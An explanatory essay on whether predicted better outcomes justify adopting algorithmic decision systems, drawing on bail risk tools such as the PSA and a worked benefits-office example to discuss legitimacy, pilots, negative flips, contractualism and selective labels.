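# When does a predicted better outcome from an algorithmic decision-maker justify adopting it?

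## What it means to let an algorithm decide

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to recommend decisions to the officials and professionals who make them. Courts use it in setting bail, hospitals in diagnosis and welfare agencies in checking who is eligible for benefits. In driverless cars, software makes the moment-to-moment choices that put passengers and pedestrians at risk. Some of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data. Much of it is far simpler, and the simplest only adds up a few points on a form. A decision system is the software together with the rules for who sees the output, what they must do with it and when they may depart from it. The decision subject is the person the decision is about.

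The usual argument for adopting a decision system is that it is expected to improve outcomes, for example by reducing crashes, missed tumours, or the jailing of people who would have come to court anyway. The improvement is estimated against a baseline, normally how human decision-makers perform now, and is called the predicted gain. People disagree about how far a predicted gain justifies adoption, and their disagreement is hard to follow without a few distinctions, which one example can illustrate.

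Police have arrested a woman for shoplifting and taken her to the county jail. No court has found her guilty. A court office must decide whether she waits for her trial at home or in a cell, and on what conditions. Judges making this decision ordinarily consider, among other concerns, the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and the risk that she will commit a new crime before the case ends, as Imai and colleagues explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The consensus is that courts should avoid jailing people before trial unless those risks are high enough.

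### Prediction, decision and outcome

Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, to predict how likely a defendant is to miss court. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the pretrial-reform group Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the tool uses nine factors to predict missed hearings, new arrests and new violent arrests. Only four of them count towards the score for missed hearings: whether the defendant had another charge pending when arrested, has any earlier conviction, missed a hearing in the past two years, or missed one before that. Each factor carries points, and the total converts to a score from 1 to 6.

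Judges also make predictions, but from different information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, represents the algorithm's prediction as f(X) and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). X is the information in the records, U is what a judge can see but the records lack, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness. A judge may therefore know more than the algorithm and still predict worse, because noise also affects the judge's prediction.

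Each prediction needs a cut-off before it becomes a decision. Suppose a well-calibrated model puts the woman's chance of missing court at 35%. If the office jails a hundred people like her, it prevents about 35 missed hearings and locks up about 65 people who would have turned up. A lower cut-off prevents more missed hearings but also jails more people who would have turned up. No amount of data can settle where to set the cut-off, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice as normative rather than empirical. The decision may also depend on more than risk. At sentencing, for instance, judges also consider deterrence and what the offender deserves.

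Before a court system starts using the PSA, APPR requires it to draw up a release conditions matrix, a local policy that matches scores to release conditions. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, reproduces New Jersey's matrix. It is a grid with a cell for each combination of the scores for missed hearings and new arrests, coloured from green for the least restrictive recommendation to red for the most. Because each matrix is local, two counties can give the same woman identical scores and make different recommendations.

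The outcome is what happens after the decision, such as whether the defendant comes to court. The decision helps to shape the outcome, which is why conditions such as monitoring exist. It can also have effects that the score doesn't measure. Time in jail, for example, can affect her work, her mental health and her family.

Keeping these apart matters for any claim of improvement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool may predict well and yet no better than judges do. It may predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions once they receive it as advice, perhaps because they ignore it. A predicted gain is a claim about outcomes, and a good accuracy figure is only one of the things it needs. (Whether the gains forecast for bail are real is an empirical question with a literature of its own.)

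### Where the rule comes from

Software needs a rule for turning facts about a person into an output. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three kinds of automation by where that rule comes from.

The office might already have a written rule, such as a schedule that fixes bail by charge and criminal record, and pay a programmer to code it. This makes decisions more consistent, because two people with the same charge and record get the same answer whoever is on shift. But written policies are often vague in places, and a programmer who clears up the vagueness makes policy without a mandate. Code can also use only the facts its designers foresaw. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an assessor filling in a form for software that decided who should get a state-provided caregiver.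 Because the person was an amputee, the assessor entered "none" in a field about foot problems.

If the judges go by experience and have no written rule, the office can try to imitate them. It gives a learning program several years of past bail rulings, and the program finds a formula that reproduces what the judges would probably have done. Anything objectionable in the old rulings is likely to survive in the new ones and to seem objective there. The formula may also reach the same answers by a worse method. An essay-grading program can match teachers' marks fairly well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which doesn't show whether an essay makes sense. But imitation also removes some of the judges' inconsistency. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 bail study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model trained only to predict the judges' own rulings did better at reducing crime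 than the judges had.

The remaining kind, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call predictive optimization, derives the rule from data rather than from the rulebook or the judges' habits. The office chooses a target, a measurable quantity to predict. It collects past cases in which the target is known, uses them to calculate how much weight each factor gets, and bases decisions on the resulting predictions. The PSA is of this kind. Its weights appear to come from a standard statistical regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy. The automated step is making the rule, which a computer or a clerk with a pencil can then apply.

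Officials drafting a bail policy traditionally argue over criteria, such as whether an old conviction should still count. In predictive optimization, the criteria are derived from data, so most of the argument moves to the target. One PSA target is a missed hearing to which the court responded with a warrant or something similar. The goal of pretrial release is harder to write down. It includes trials that go ahead, public safety, and as little jail as possible for people who have not been convicted. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan see a benefit in having to name a target, because it exposes choices that deliberation can leave obscure. But they also see a drawback, since need, desert and other things officials care about tend to drop out unless they can be fitted into the target.

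### Adviser, default, replacement

A system's role in an office's decisions is separate from the source of its rule. Kentucky's courts, for example, have used risk scores in three different roles.

In the weakest form of adoption, the system only advises the person who decides. *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) describes how a Kentucky judge deciding on bail gets risk scores and a recommendation along with the police citation, the defendant's history in the state's courts and any out-of-state record. APPR similarly describes the PSA as a tool that "does not replace judicial discretion".

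A system can also set the default. A 2011 Kentucky law required courts to consider the risk assessment and made release without a cash bond the presumption for people at low or moderate risk. Under the statute, as quoted in Darcy's *Pretrial Services Overview*, the court "shall order" release for a defendant who poses low risk. Judges could still override the recommendation, but they had to give a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* in the *Kentucky Law Journal*. A default like this puts the burden of justification on judges who depart from it, whereas under an advisory system they need no special reason to go either way. Even so, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge overruled the presumption about two-thirds of the time.

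An algorithm can also replace the judge. Since 2017, Kentucky's pretrial staff have had to check whether each defendant qualifies for what the state now calls its Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol. The protocol covers people at low to moderate risk who are charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours or, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page, certain Class D felonies, the state's lowest felony grade. If the woman in the county jail meets the criteria, a pretrial specialist can release her without contacting a judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's claim that in practice a human adjudicator always makes the final decision fits bail hearings, but it doesn't quite fit this protocol, where the remaining human task is to check whether a case meets the criteria. The protocol replaces the judge only for releases. If she fails its criteria, she goes before a judge,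 so no one stays in jail because of a score alone.

A system's official label can be misleading about how much the system decides in practice. An "advisory" system has effectively replaced the judge if the judge follows every recommendation without reading the file, while a default that judges override most of the time is hard to distinguish from advice.

### A reason, a permission, a duty

Suppose the office has good evidence that a new system would cut missed hearings by a tenth without jailing anyone extra. What follows?

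The office has at least a reason to adopt the system, that is, a consideration in favour of doing so. It has this reason as long as the gain is real and is in something worth having. But it may have a stronger reason against, for example if the system costs so much that the public defenders would lose staff.

A permission is more demanding than a reason. The office is morally permitted to adopt the algorithm only if doing so would not be wrong. The gain must outweigh the drawbacks, adoption must violate nobody's rights, and the office must have the authority to make the choice. Many acts with good results fail this test. For example, a clerk who secretly altered court files to free people he correctly judged harmless would have a reason but no permission. People often need no reason for what they are permitted to do, such as taking the left-hand path through a park, but those with the power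 to jail and release people must justify using it.

A duty to adopt the system is more demanding still, because it means the office would do wrong by *not* adopting it. Adoption can be a duty only if it is permissible, so all the earlier conditions still apply. The alternatives must also be worse. If text-message reminders would bring as many people to court, the office may adopt the system but does not have to. The burden of adoption must be one the office can reasonably be asked to bear, and the duty must belong to somebody, whether the office, the legislature or the county that pays. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) similarly note in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that finding a way to make an automated system legitimate does not oblige anyone to use it, and that in many cases abolition will be the better course.

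### What, how and who

In cases like this one, the difference between having a reason to act and being permitted to act depends largely on power. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, gives the standard philosophical account in *Automatic Authorities* (2024): A has power over B if A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do, by changing B's prospects, options, beliefs or desires. The court office clearly has power over the woman in jail. Lazar holds that such power is open to objection whatever its purpose, because it limits her freedom by exposing her to interference and places her below the people who decide. If the public had no part in setting it up, it also leaves the community with less control over its own affairs.

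Lazar divides the justification of power into three questions: what the power is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. Here, the aim might be fewer missed hearings and less needless jail. In using its power, the office should treat like cases alike, submit to review, give the woman reasons she can understand, and let her contest the result. The third question is whether the people using the power have the right to make this decision about her.

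A predicted gain bears mostly on the first question. Lazar allows that a good enough result may outweigh the objections to power, but thinks that only satisfactory answers to all three questions can remove them. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), his example of mere outweighing is emergency power used against a grave and urgent threat, which he thinks should be rare. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, he states that new or newly intense power must "in general" meet the *how* and *who* standards to be permissible all things considered. Some philosophers disagree, holding that whoever uses power for the right ends and in the right way thereby earns the right to it. On that view, a predicted gain does considerably more to justify adopting the algorithm.

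Three terms belong to the *who* question. Legitimacy is the moral standing of a decision-maker to hold power over decision subjects, as distinct from how well the decision-maker uses it. Stone and Mittelstadt use the example of bail, asking why Magistrate Smith is entitled to set my conditions and Joe is not. Joe may forecast better, but that alone would not give him the standing to decide. Legitimacy also differs from public acceptance, since the public can trust a decision-maker that doesn't deserve it, as it did with Enron. Authorization is the process that gives a decision-maker this standing. The usual candidates are consent and a democratic vote, and theories differ over which of them works and when. Authority is the power to give others a duty to comply. The woman has to report every week if a judge orders her to, whereas a risk score of 5 creates no duty by itself.

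Writers use "authority" and "legitimacy" differently. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar uses "authority" to mean the right to govern, and notes that most political philosophers call this "legitimacy". He reserves "legitimacy" for the question of how power is exercised. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use "legitimacy" more broadly, for whether it is morally justifiable to automate a given decision at all.

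In the court office, the *who* question also concerns more than one party. A private foundation developed the PSA and chose its nine factors, and local officials draw up the matrix. In Kentucky, the state's Supreme Court gave pretrial staff the power to release people without a judge. Stone and Mittelstadt demand legitimacy from anyone whose choices about a system's design, deployment or use substantially affect decision subjects, so on their account both the foundation and the judge must meet that demand. They exempt powers that an earlier process has made legitimate, such as an employer's lawful power to hire. But when automation brings in a new party, or changes what an existing one can do, they count the result as a new relation of power that needs its own justification.

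## The argument from better outcomes, premise by premise

People who defend a decision system by its forecast tend to leave most of their argument unstated. Set out in full, in about its strongest form, it has six premises:

1. The forecast is that the system will do better than the baseline.
2. The gain will hold in use.
3. The measured outcome is what the decision is for.
4. Deciding this way wrongs nobody.
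5. The adopter is entitled to decide this way.
6. No available alternative is better.

So the adopter should adopt the system.

Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true. Premise 2 fails if officials ignore the system, and premise 3 fails if the system's target is a poor measure of the goal. A correct decision can also wrong someone. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka argues that a person facing life in prison, or the refusal of a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from somebody who grasps what is at stake for her. On this view, handing the decision to software degrades her even if human experts would have agreed with the result. Premise 5 concerns Lazar's *who* question, which a good forecast alone does not settle.

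Premises 1 and 6 overlap, since the baseline is itself an alternative. They are worth keeping separate because forecasters often compare a system only with current practice, so the office doesn't learn how the system compares with its other options.

A weaker conclusion requires fewer premises. Premises 1 to 3 are enough to establish a reason to adopt a system, and a decent chance of a real gain is enough to satisfy them. Showing that adoption is permissible also requires premises 4 and 5 but, within limits, not premise 6. An office may pick a good system over a slightly better one, though it would struggle to justify a clearly worse one at the same price. The conclusion that an office "should" adopt the system requires all six premises, but it still falls short of a duty, which has further conditions.

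### The defenders

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and former White House regulatory official, argues for premise 1. People who judge cases are noisy, and they are also biased, meaning they err in a consistent direction. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), he argues that algorithms eliminate noise, which reduces errors and prevents unequal treatment, and that they can reduce bias because they rely on statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts. In his lecture *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, he gives the example of bail decisions, where judges give the current charge too much weight and so are too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. If lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces both noise and bias, Sunstein has said, "the moral case for using the algorithm starts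 to look really strong". But in the lecture he also describes algorithms that outperform people as "usually not spectacularly superior", and says they may never predict some things well, such as which strangers will fall in love.

Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts most of this in theory but thinks empirical and technical details complicate it, including the point about noise. A program gives the same answer to the same facts every time, but somebody had to choose that program. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) examines sets of models with nearly equal accuracy and finds that even a small tolerance for error lets many individual decisions flip between one model and another. A claimant near the cut-off may lose her case because the developer happened to pick one of several similarly accurate models over another, which is arbitrary in much the same way as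 being assigned a harsh judge.

In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (2021) collect evidence of how badly people make decisions. One study found that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after upset losses by the state university's football team. Another found that a ten-degree rise in outdoor temperature made immigration judges 7% less likely to rule for the applicant. Ludwig and Mullainathan also criticize the algorithms that courts have adopted, many of which proved no more accurate than judges or had no effect on outcomes. They blame shoddy construction, and point out that American regulators demand randomized trials of a new drug but nothing similar for an algorithm. They are optimistic because algorithms are easier to fix than people. An auditor with access to an algorithm can test it and a programmer can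 adjust it, whereas two decades of published evidence on discrimination in hiring have changed little about how employers behave. This is a good argument for building and testing algorithms, but a weaker one for adopting whichever system is available today.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimate how much society benefits per dollar of net government spending on algorithms for bail, heart-attack testing, workplace-safety inspections and college course placement. The ratio is infinite in all four cases because, on their estimates, each system saves the government more than it costs. They also estimate that better-targeted safety inspections would prevent nearly 16,000 serious injuries. Yet they say they are not arguing for scaling the systems up. Only the benefits of the course-placement system come from a randomized trial, and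 nobody can know how officials will respond to a system until they have it. They call for more research and more trials, and premise 1 is nearly enough to support that conclusion.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, asks what could justify giving software decisions with a moral component when there is no agreed theory of moral reasoning to program into it. Conitzer, in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, gives seven reasons:

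- speed, as when a car must brake or swerve around a crash
- scale, as when a company makes millions of small choices about whom to show a sensitive advertisement
- optimization too complex for people, as in matching kidney donors to patients
- better knowledge of consequences, as in designing drugs
- a process that officials can set in advance and nobody can bribe
- people who are drunk, tired or personally involved
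- lower cost

Some of these reasons have little to do with better outcomes for decision subjects. In Conitzer's example of cost-saving, a government health hotline uses software even though callers would do better with a trained person, and the savings could pay for preventive care. Each reason also brings its own risk. When software is used for its speed, nobody can review a decision before it takes effect, so there is no inherent limit on how bad the consequences can be. Letting officials overrule the software loses some of the benefit of a fixed policy, but preventing them from doing so lets its mistakes stand. Conitzer does not claim that the benefits outweigh the harms in any of these cases.

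### Keeping the baseline is also a choice

Suppose an office decides 10,000 disability-benefit claims a year and gets 12% of them wrong. For simplicity, assume every error is a refusal of someone who qualifies. If the head of the office turns down a system that would get 9% wrong, 1,200 people a year will be denied money they are entitled to, rather than 900, even though she may feel that she has done nothing.

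Sunstein and Vermeule make this point about governments in general in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*. A private citizen can perhaps appeal to the difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it, but they think this distinction is misleading when applied to a government, which they consider a special kind of moral agent. They also think people neglect "statistical lives", the victims whom nobody can name in advance. American courts mostly disagree, and since the 1980s they have seldom held governments liable for failing to act.

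The benefits office has less of an excuse than a government that fails to prevent a murder, because its own caseworkers issue the 1,200 refusals. Even someone who puts great weight on the distinction between acts and omissions can't call the current practice an omission. The office must therefore justify keeping its practice as well as changing it. But a change isn't permissible just because it lowers the count. Many people, for example, would oppose the death penalty even if they were sure that it deterred murder.

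### Adopt, test or wait

Forecasts can be wrong, so suppose there is a 30% chance that the system gets 15% of claims wrong in use. If the forecast is right, the system makes 300 fewer errors a year than the caseworkers. If the error rate is 15%, it makes 300 more. The expected gain in the first year of full use is 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 300 = 120 fewer errors, compared with 300 in the forecast.

The gain after that depends on what the office learns and whether it can act on the information. Assume that a year of full use and a year's pilot on 1,000 claims would each reveal the true error rate.

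| Policy | Errors saved in year one | Errors saved in years two and three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adoption, reversible | 120 | 420 | 540 |
| Pilot on 1,000 claims, then decide | 12 | 420 | 432 |
| Full adoption, irreversible | 120 | 240 | 360 |

If an office can back out, it keeps the system only if the system works, so the expected value of the last two years is 0.7 × 600 = 420. Otherwise, the expected value is 120 in every year.

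Full adoption is expected to produce 108 fewer errors than a pilot if the office can reverse it, but more errors than a pilot if it can't. Even when the office can reverse it, a year of full use misjudges 300 extra people if the system fails, compared with 30 in a pilot. Full adoption loses its advantage over the pilot once the chance of failure reaches 50%, whereas the pilot is worth running until failure is about 95% likely.

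In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) works out a general version. In his model, a planner discovers harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt fully or not at all, and should sometimes adopt despite expecting a net loss in the first period, in order to learn about the harms. If adoption is irreversible, partial adoption can be best. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend gradual adoption. Gans traces the difference to their assumption that knowledge of the harms arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. For the benefits office, that would be like running the system on live claims for a year without acting on its outputs. If this revealed the true error rate, waiting would prevent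 420 errors over the three years, only 12 fewer than the pilot would prevent.

A pilot can measure the overall error rate fairly easily, provided the office can find out which refusals were mistakes. On 1,000 claims, a working system should make about 90 errors and a failing one about 150, and chance will usually shift those figures by only ten or so. Other harms appear only at scale, for example when claimants' advisers learn which answers the system rewards. If a pilot on a tenth of the claims had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a failing system, as in Gans's model, the pilot's value would drop from 432 to 351, even if the office could still reverse full adoption later.

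Some researchers nevertheless support staged testing. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans calls for small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use the evidence to decide whether to release the algorithm or withdraw it.

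An office may also overestimate its ability to return to its old process. Experienced caseworkers leave, and those who stay get out of practice. New York's courts used one bail tool from 2003 until 2019, and Ludwig and Mullainathan report that it showed signs of miscalibration by race. An office that can't say who would switch its system off, and at what error rate, should probably assume that the bottom row of the table applies.

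### Better than what?

Premise 6 covers alternatives to the system as well as pilots and delays, which are still ways of using it. Suppose a one-page checklist would reliably reduce the caseworkers' error rate to 10%. It would prevent 200 errors a year, or 600 over three years, which is more than any policy in the table, although the system has the better forecast. A developer who compared the system only with unaided caseworkers would miss this.

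A simple rule does nearly as well as an algorithm in some cases but not in others. Ludwig and colleagues mention an algorithm for placing college students that did much better than a very simple rule, and another for predicting police misconduct that did only modestly better than counting each officer's past incidents. Simple rules can also create problems. States introduced sentencing guidelines in the 1970s partly to make judges more consistent, but Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest that the guidelines may just have moved discretion to prosecutors, who choose the charges.

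Many officials would rather train their staff better. Human bias is hard to change, which is a reason not to expect too much from training, but the office could also give caseworkers more time per file or have a colleague check every refusal. Both cost money, as does an algorithmic system. Ludwig and colleagues put the cost of New York's newer bail tool at about $4 million, which a large city can recover but a small suburb building its own tool might not.

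The office could also spend the money on providing more of whatever it is rationing. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) derives conditions under which better prediction improves welfare more than expanding access does, and others under which it improves welfare less. In a made-up example, a job-training scheme has 1,000 places, and 60% of them go to people it helps. A system that raised this to 70% would help 100 more people. Adding 200 places would help just as many if half of them went to people who benefit, and more if the share were higher.

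Forecasts that hold the number of places fixed can leave out this comparison. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024) estimates that admitting Danish college students by algorithm would raise government revenue by at least $86 million a year for each cohort. Both policies behind that figure reject the lowest-ranked 10% of students, so the estimate doesn't cover whether Denmark would gain more by rejecting fewer.

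The available alternatives depend on who is choosing. The head of the benefits office can't hire fifty caseworkers without a budget, so premise 6 may be true for her but false for the legislature that funds her office.

### The people newly misjudged

Suppose the forecast is correct and errors fall from 1,200 to 900. Some of those 900 errors may be new. If 400 people are misjudged either way, the system avoids 800 of the caseworkers' errors but misjudges 500 people whom the caseworkers would have judged correctly.

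Engineers meet the same problem when they update software. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such cases among all N cases:

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1(ŷ_new ≠ y and ŷ_old = y)

Here y is the right answer, each ŷ is a model's answer, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition is met and 0 otherwise. For the benefits office the rate is 500/10,000, or 5%. The two error rates alone don't determine this figure, because they are compatible with anything from 0 to 900 newly misjudged people. Engineers treat negative flips as a defect to reduce. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that they can disrupt whatever depends on the old answers, and that in extreme cases they are not limited to borderline cases.

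On an aggregative view, the office adds up gains and losses across people. If all the refusals are equally bad, sparing 800 people outweighs misjudging 500, and the 500 have been unlucky but not wronged. Someone who believes in first doing no harm might count new victims more heavily. The system then does more harm than good if a new error counts for more than 1.6 old ones.

*The Application Matters* (2026) tests that kind of weighting on Russian roulette. A player may swap a gun that kills one time in six for one that kills one time in seven. If the results with the two guns are independent, the swap has a 6/42 chance of saving a player who would have died and a 5/42 chance of killing one who would have lived. Anyone who counts a death the swap causes as more than 1.2 times as bad as a death it prevents must therefore tell the player to keep the deadlier gun.

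The main rival to adding up is contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person. On this theory, one person's claim gets no stronger because others share it. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the standard example, in which saving Ann's life comes before sparing any number of people a mild headache. Contractualists disagree about risk. On the ex ante view, a complaint is weaker the less probable the harm was, as judged before the decision. A claimant's risk of wrongful refusal is 12% with the caseworkers and 10.8% with the system, even allowing for the chance that the system fails. If that is true of every claimant, the office can tell each of the 500 that it did what was best for her on the information it had. On the ex post view, complaints depend on the harm that people end up suffering.

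Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case that Rüger describes. A virus will kill a million children. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. On the ex post view, the paralysing vaccine is better, because the other will almost certainly leave some children dead, and a death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick chooses the riskier vaccine because it is the better bet for each child. But he would reject a third vaccine that cures 999,000 children and is certain not to save 1,000 whom the doctors can identify.

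Rüger then changes the case so that tests have shown the vaccine will fail exactly 1,000 children, but the doctors have lost the records. As far as anyone knows, each child's risk is again one in a thousand, so Frick has to allow the vaccine. Rüger thinks that losing the records can't change whether the vaccine is permissible. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, instead argues that people whose fate is already fixed have a full complaint whether or not anyone can identify them, while people who face a truly random draw have a complaint discounted by the odds.

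A decision system is closer to the lost records than to a random draw, because once the office has installed it, a claimant's file determines the answer. The amputee whose assessor entered "none" under foot problems therefore did not have a 91% chance of a correct decision. A claimant whose caseworker turns harsh on hot afternoons may have had some chance of one. If so, then on Steuwer's view, removing noise can strengthen the complaints of the people an algorithm misjudges, even though Sunstein counts it in favour of algorithms. How much it strengthens them depends on whether a caseworker's moods are really random or only look that way from outside.

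Even a full complaint can't be enough to rule out a system. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that genuinely avoid aggregation would rule out all action if extended to ordinary risky conduct. Any way of deciding 10,000 claims will misjudge somebody. Caseworkers have fixed biases too, so some of the 800 would have an equally strong complaint if the office kept the baseline. When the complaints on both sides are equally strong, contractualists find it hard to explain why the number of people on each side should settle the matter. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's admission that the part of his book on aggregation seemed to him the "least satisfactory". Aggregators and contractualists disagree more clearly when the stakes are unequal. If the system spares 800 people a late payment but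 causes 50 others to lose their homes, an aggregator has to weigh the totals, whereas a contractualist can side with the 50 however many late payments the system prevents.

The ex ante defence also fails if the risk doesn't fall for everyone, and *Be Intentional About Fairness!* finds that flips between models can be spread unevenly across demographic groups. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 claimants have a psychiatric condition. The caseworkers misjudge 12% of claimants whether or not they have the condition, while the system misjudges 15% of those who have it and 7.5% of the rest, or 9% overall. The office can't tell the claimants with the condition that it chose what was best for them, and it may not notice the problem. A pilot on 1,000 claims would include about 200 of these claimants. The system would misjudge roughly 30 of them and the caseworkers 24, a difference that could easily be due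 to chance. To detect the higher error rate, the office would have to put more of these claimants into the pilot or count their errors separately through a full year of use.

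## Is the predicted gain real? Evidence from bail decisions

A court that jails a defendant before trial because of what she might do if released can't later check whether she would have done it, the way a benefits office can reopen a refused claim and check whether the claimant qualified. Any claim that an algorithm would have ruled better is therefore partly a claim about what jailed defendants would have done if released.

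Researchers have studied bail unusually closely because its outcomes are fairly clear, at least for missed hearings. Arrests are a poorer measure of crime. The results seem to conflict. In one team's simulation, using an algorithm cut crime by almost a quarter without increasing the number of people jailed. Another team found that nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. But in the first randomized trial in a working court, giving judges an algorithm's advice did not measurably change their accuracy.

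### Selective labels

Suppose a judge rules on 1,000 defendants, releasing 700 and jailing 300. Of the 700 released, 105 fail, meaning they miss court or commit a new offence.

An algorithm would also jail 300 people, but not the same ones. It would jail 150 of those the judge released and release 150 of those she jailed. Court records show that 45 of the 150 people it would have jailed did fail, so jailing them would have left 60 failures. But the records can't show how many of the 150 people it would have released would have failed, because they were in jail. If their failure rate is r, the algorithm's total is

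60 + 150r

The algorithm has fewer failures than the judge's 105 only if r is below 30%. It has 75 if r is 10% and 120 if r is 40%. The records are compatible with any value of r, so the algorithm's total could be anywhere from 60 to 210.

This gap, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observed, is called selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Selective Labels Problem* that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision-makers it would assist or replace. Doctors have the same problem with patients they never tested, and banks with applicants they turned down.

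One way to estimate r, the rate at which the 150 would have failed if released, is to use the failure rate of released defendants with the same age, charges and record. This works only if nothing else the judge saw helped predict failure, which is a large part of what the comparison was meant to test. If the matched defendants failed 12% of the time, the algorithm's total comes to 78, about 26% better than the judge's. But the judge released them and jailed these 150, perhaps for a reason that isn't in the records, such as being told they were leaving the state. In that case r is higher than 12%, and it could be higher than 30%. If she jailed them only because she was tired, 12% may be about right.

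A better remedy uses the differences between judges. Many courts assign cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 of them fail, while a lenient judge releases 800 of 1,000 similar defendants and 135 fail. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus 100 more, then 30 of those extra 100 fail. Her cases therefore show what happens when a court releases some of the people the strict judge would have jailed.

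This method also has weaknesses. The two judges may disagree about who is risky as well as about how much risk to accept, so the 800 people the lenient judge releases may not include all 700 whom the other judge releases. The lenient judge also still jails 200 people, and researchers can't observe what they would have done if released. They have to extrapolate to these people or try a range of assumptions about them.

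### How well the tools predict

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare research on a tool to the phases of drug testing. Studies of the tool's predictions are like early trials, which check basic safety. Studies of its performance against judges are like mid-sized trials, which compare the drug with a placebo or the current treatment. Studies of its effect as advice are like large trials, which measure what the drug does for patients.

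Most studies of prediction report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who failed than to a randomly chosen one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Even at 0.73, a tool puts such a pair in the wrong order about 27% of the time. Sentencing tools scored between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

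Plain accuracy figures often look more impressive than the AUC but are less informative. If 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will is 95% accurate. The AUC, however, depends only on the order of the scores, so a tool could rank defendants well while calling a 20% risk a 40% one. That error would matter a great deal to a court deciding where to put its cut-off, but few studies check for it. Selective labels are also a problem, because a study that follows up released defendants can't test a tool on the people judges jailed.

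An algorithm with modest accuracy can still predict better than a person. An earlier experiment had found that lay people predicted reoffending about as well as statistical algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it and got nearly the same result, but in three other datasets the algorithms predicted better. The gap was especially wide when participants weren't told after each answer whether they had been right. The algorithms also did better when both they and the participants had more risk factors to consider. Judges seldom get immediate feedback, so the version without it is closer to a courtroom. It still differs from one because the participants were not judges and saw only a tidy list of facts.

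### Algorithm against judge

The best-known forecast for bail comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They used records from New York City to train an algorithm that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had made the release decisions. In the simulations, either crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or the share in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

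"Crime" here mostly means missed court dates. For the judge with 1,000 defendants, gains of this size would mean either 79 failures instead of 105 or 174 people in jail instead of 300. A court could aim for part of each gain, but it couldn't get both in full.

Much of the gain comes from the judges' handling of high-risk defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released people with a predicted 75% risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed more people, but they drew the extra people from the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest defendants whom lenient judges released. That leaves plenty of room to release low-risk people and jail high-risk people in their place.

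Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with selective labels by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges of differing leniency. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried several assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

A fair comparison must also account for what judges were trying to achieve. A judge who worries mainly about violence may accept more missed hearings than the algorithm would, so scoring her on missed hearings would make her look worse than she is. New York's bail law limits this problem by restricting what judges may consider. The simulated gains also extended to every category of crime, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve them while reducing racial disparities.

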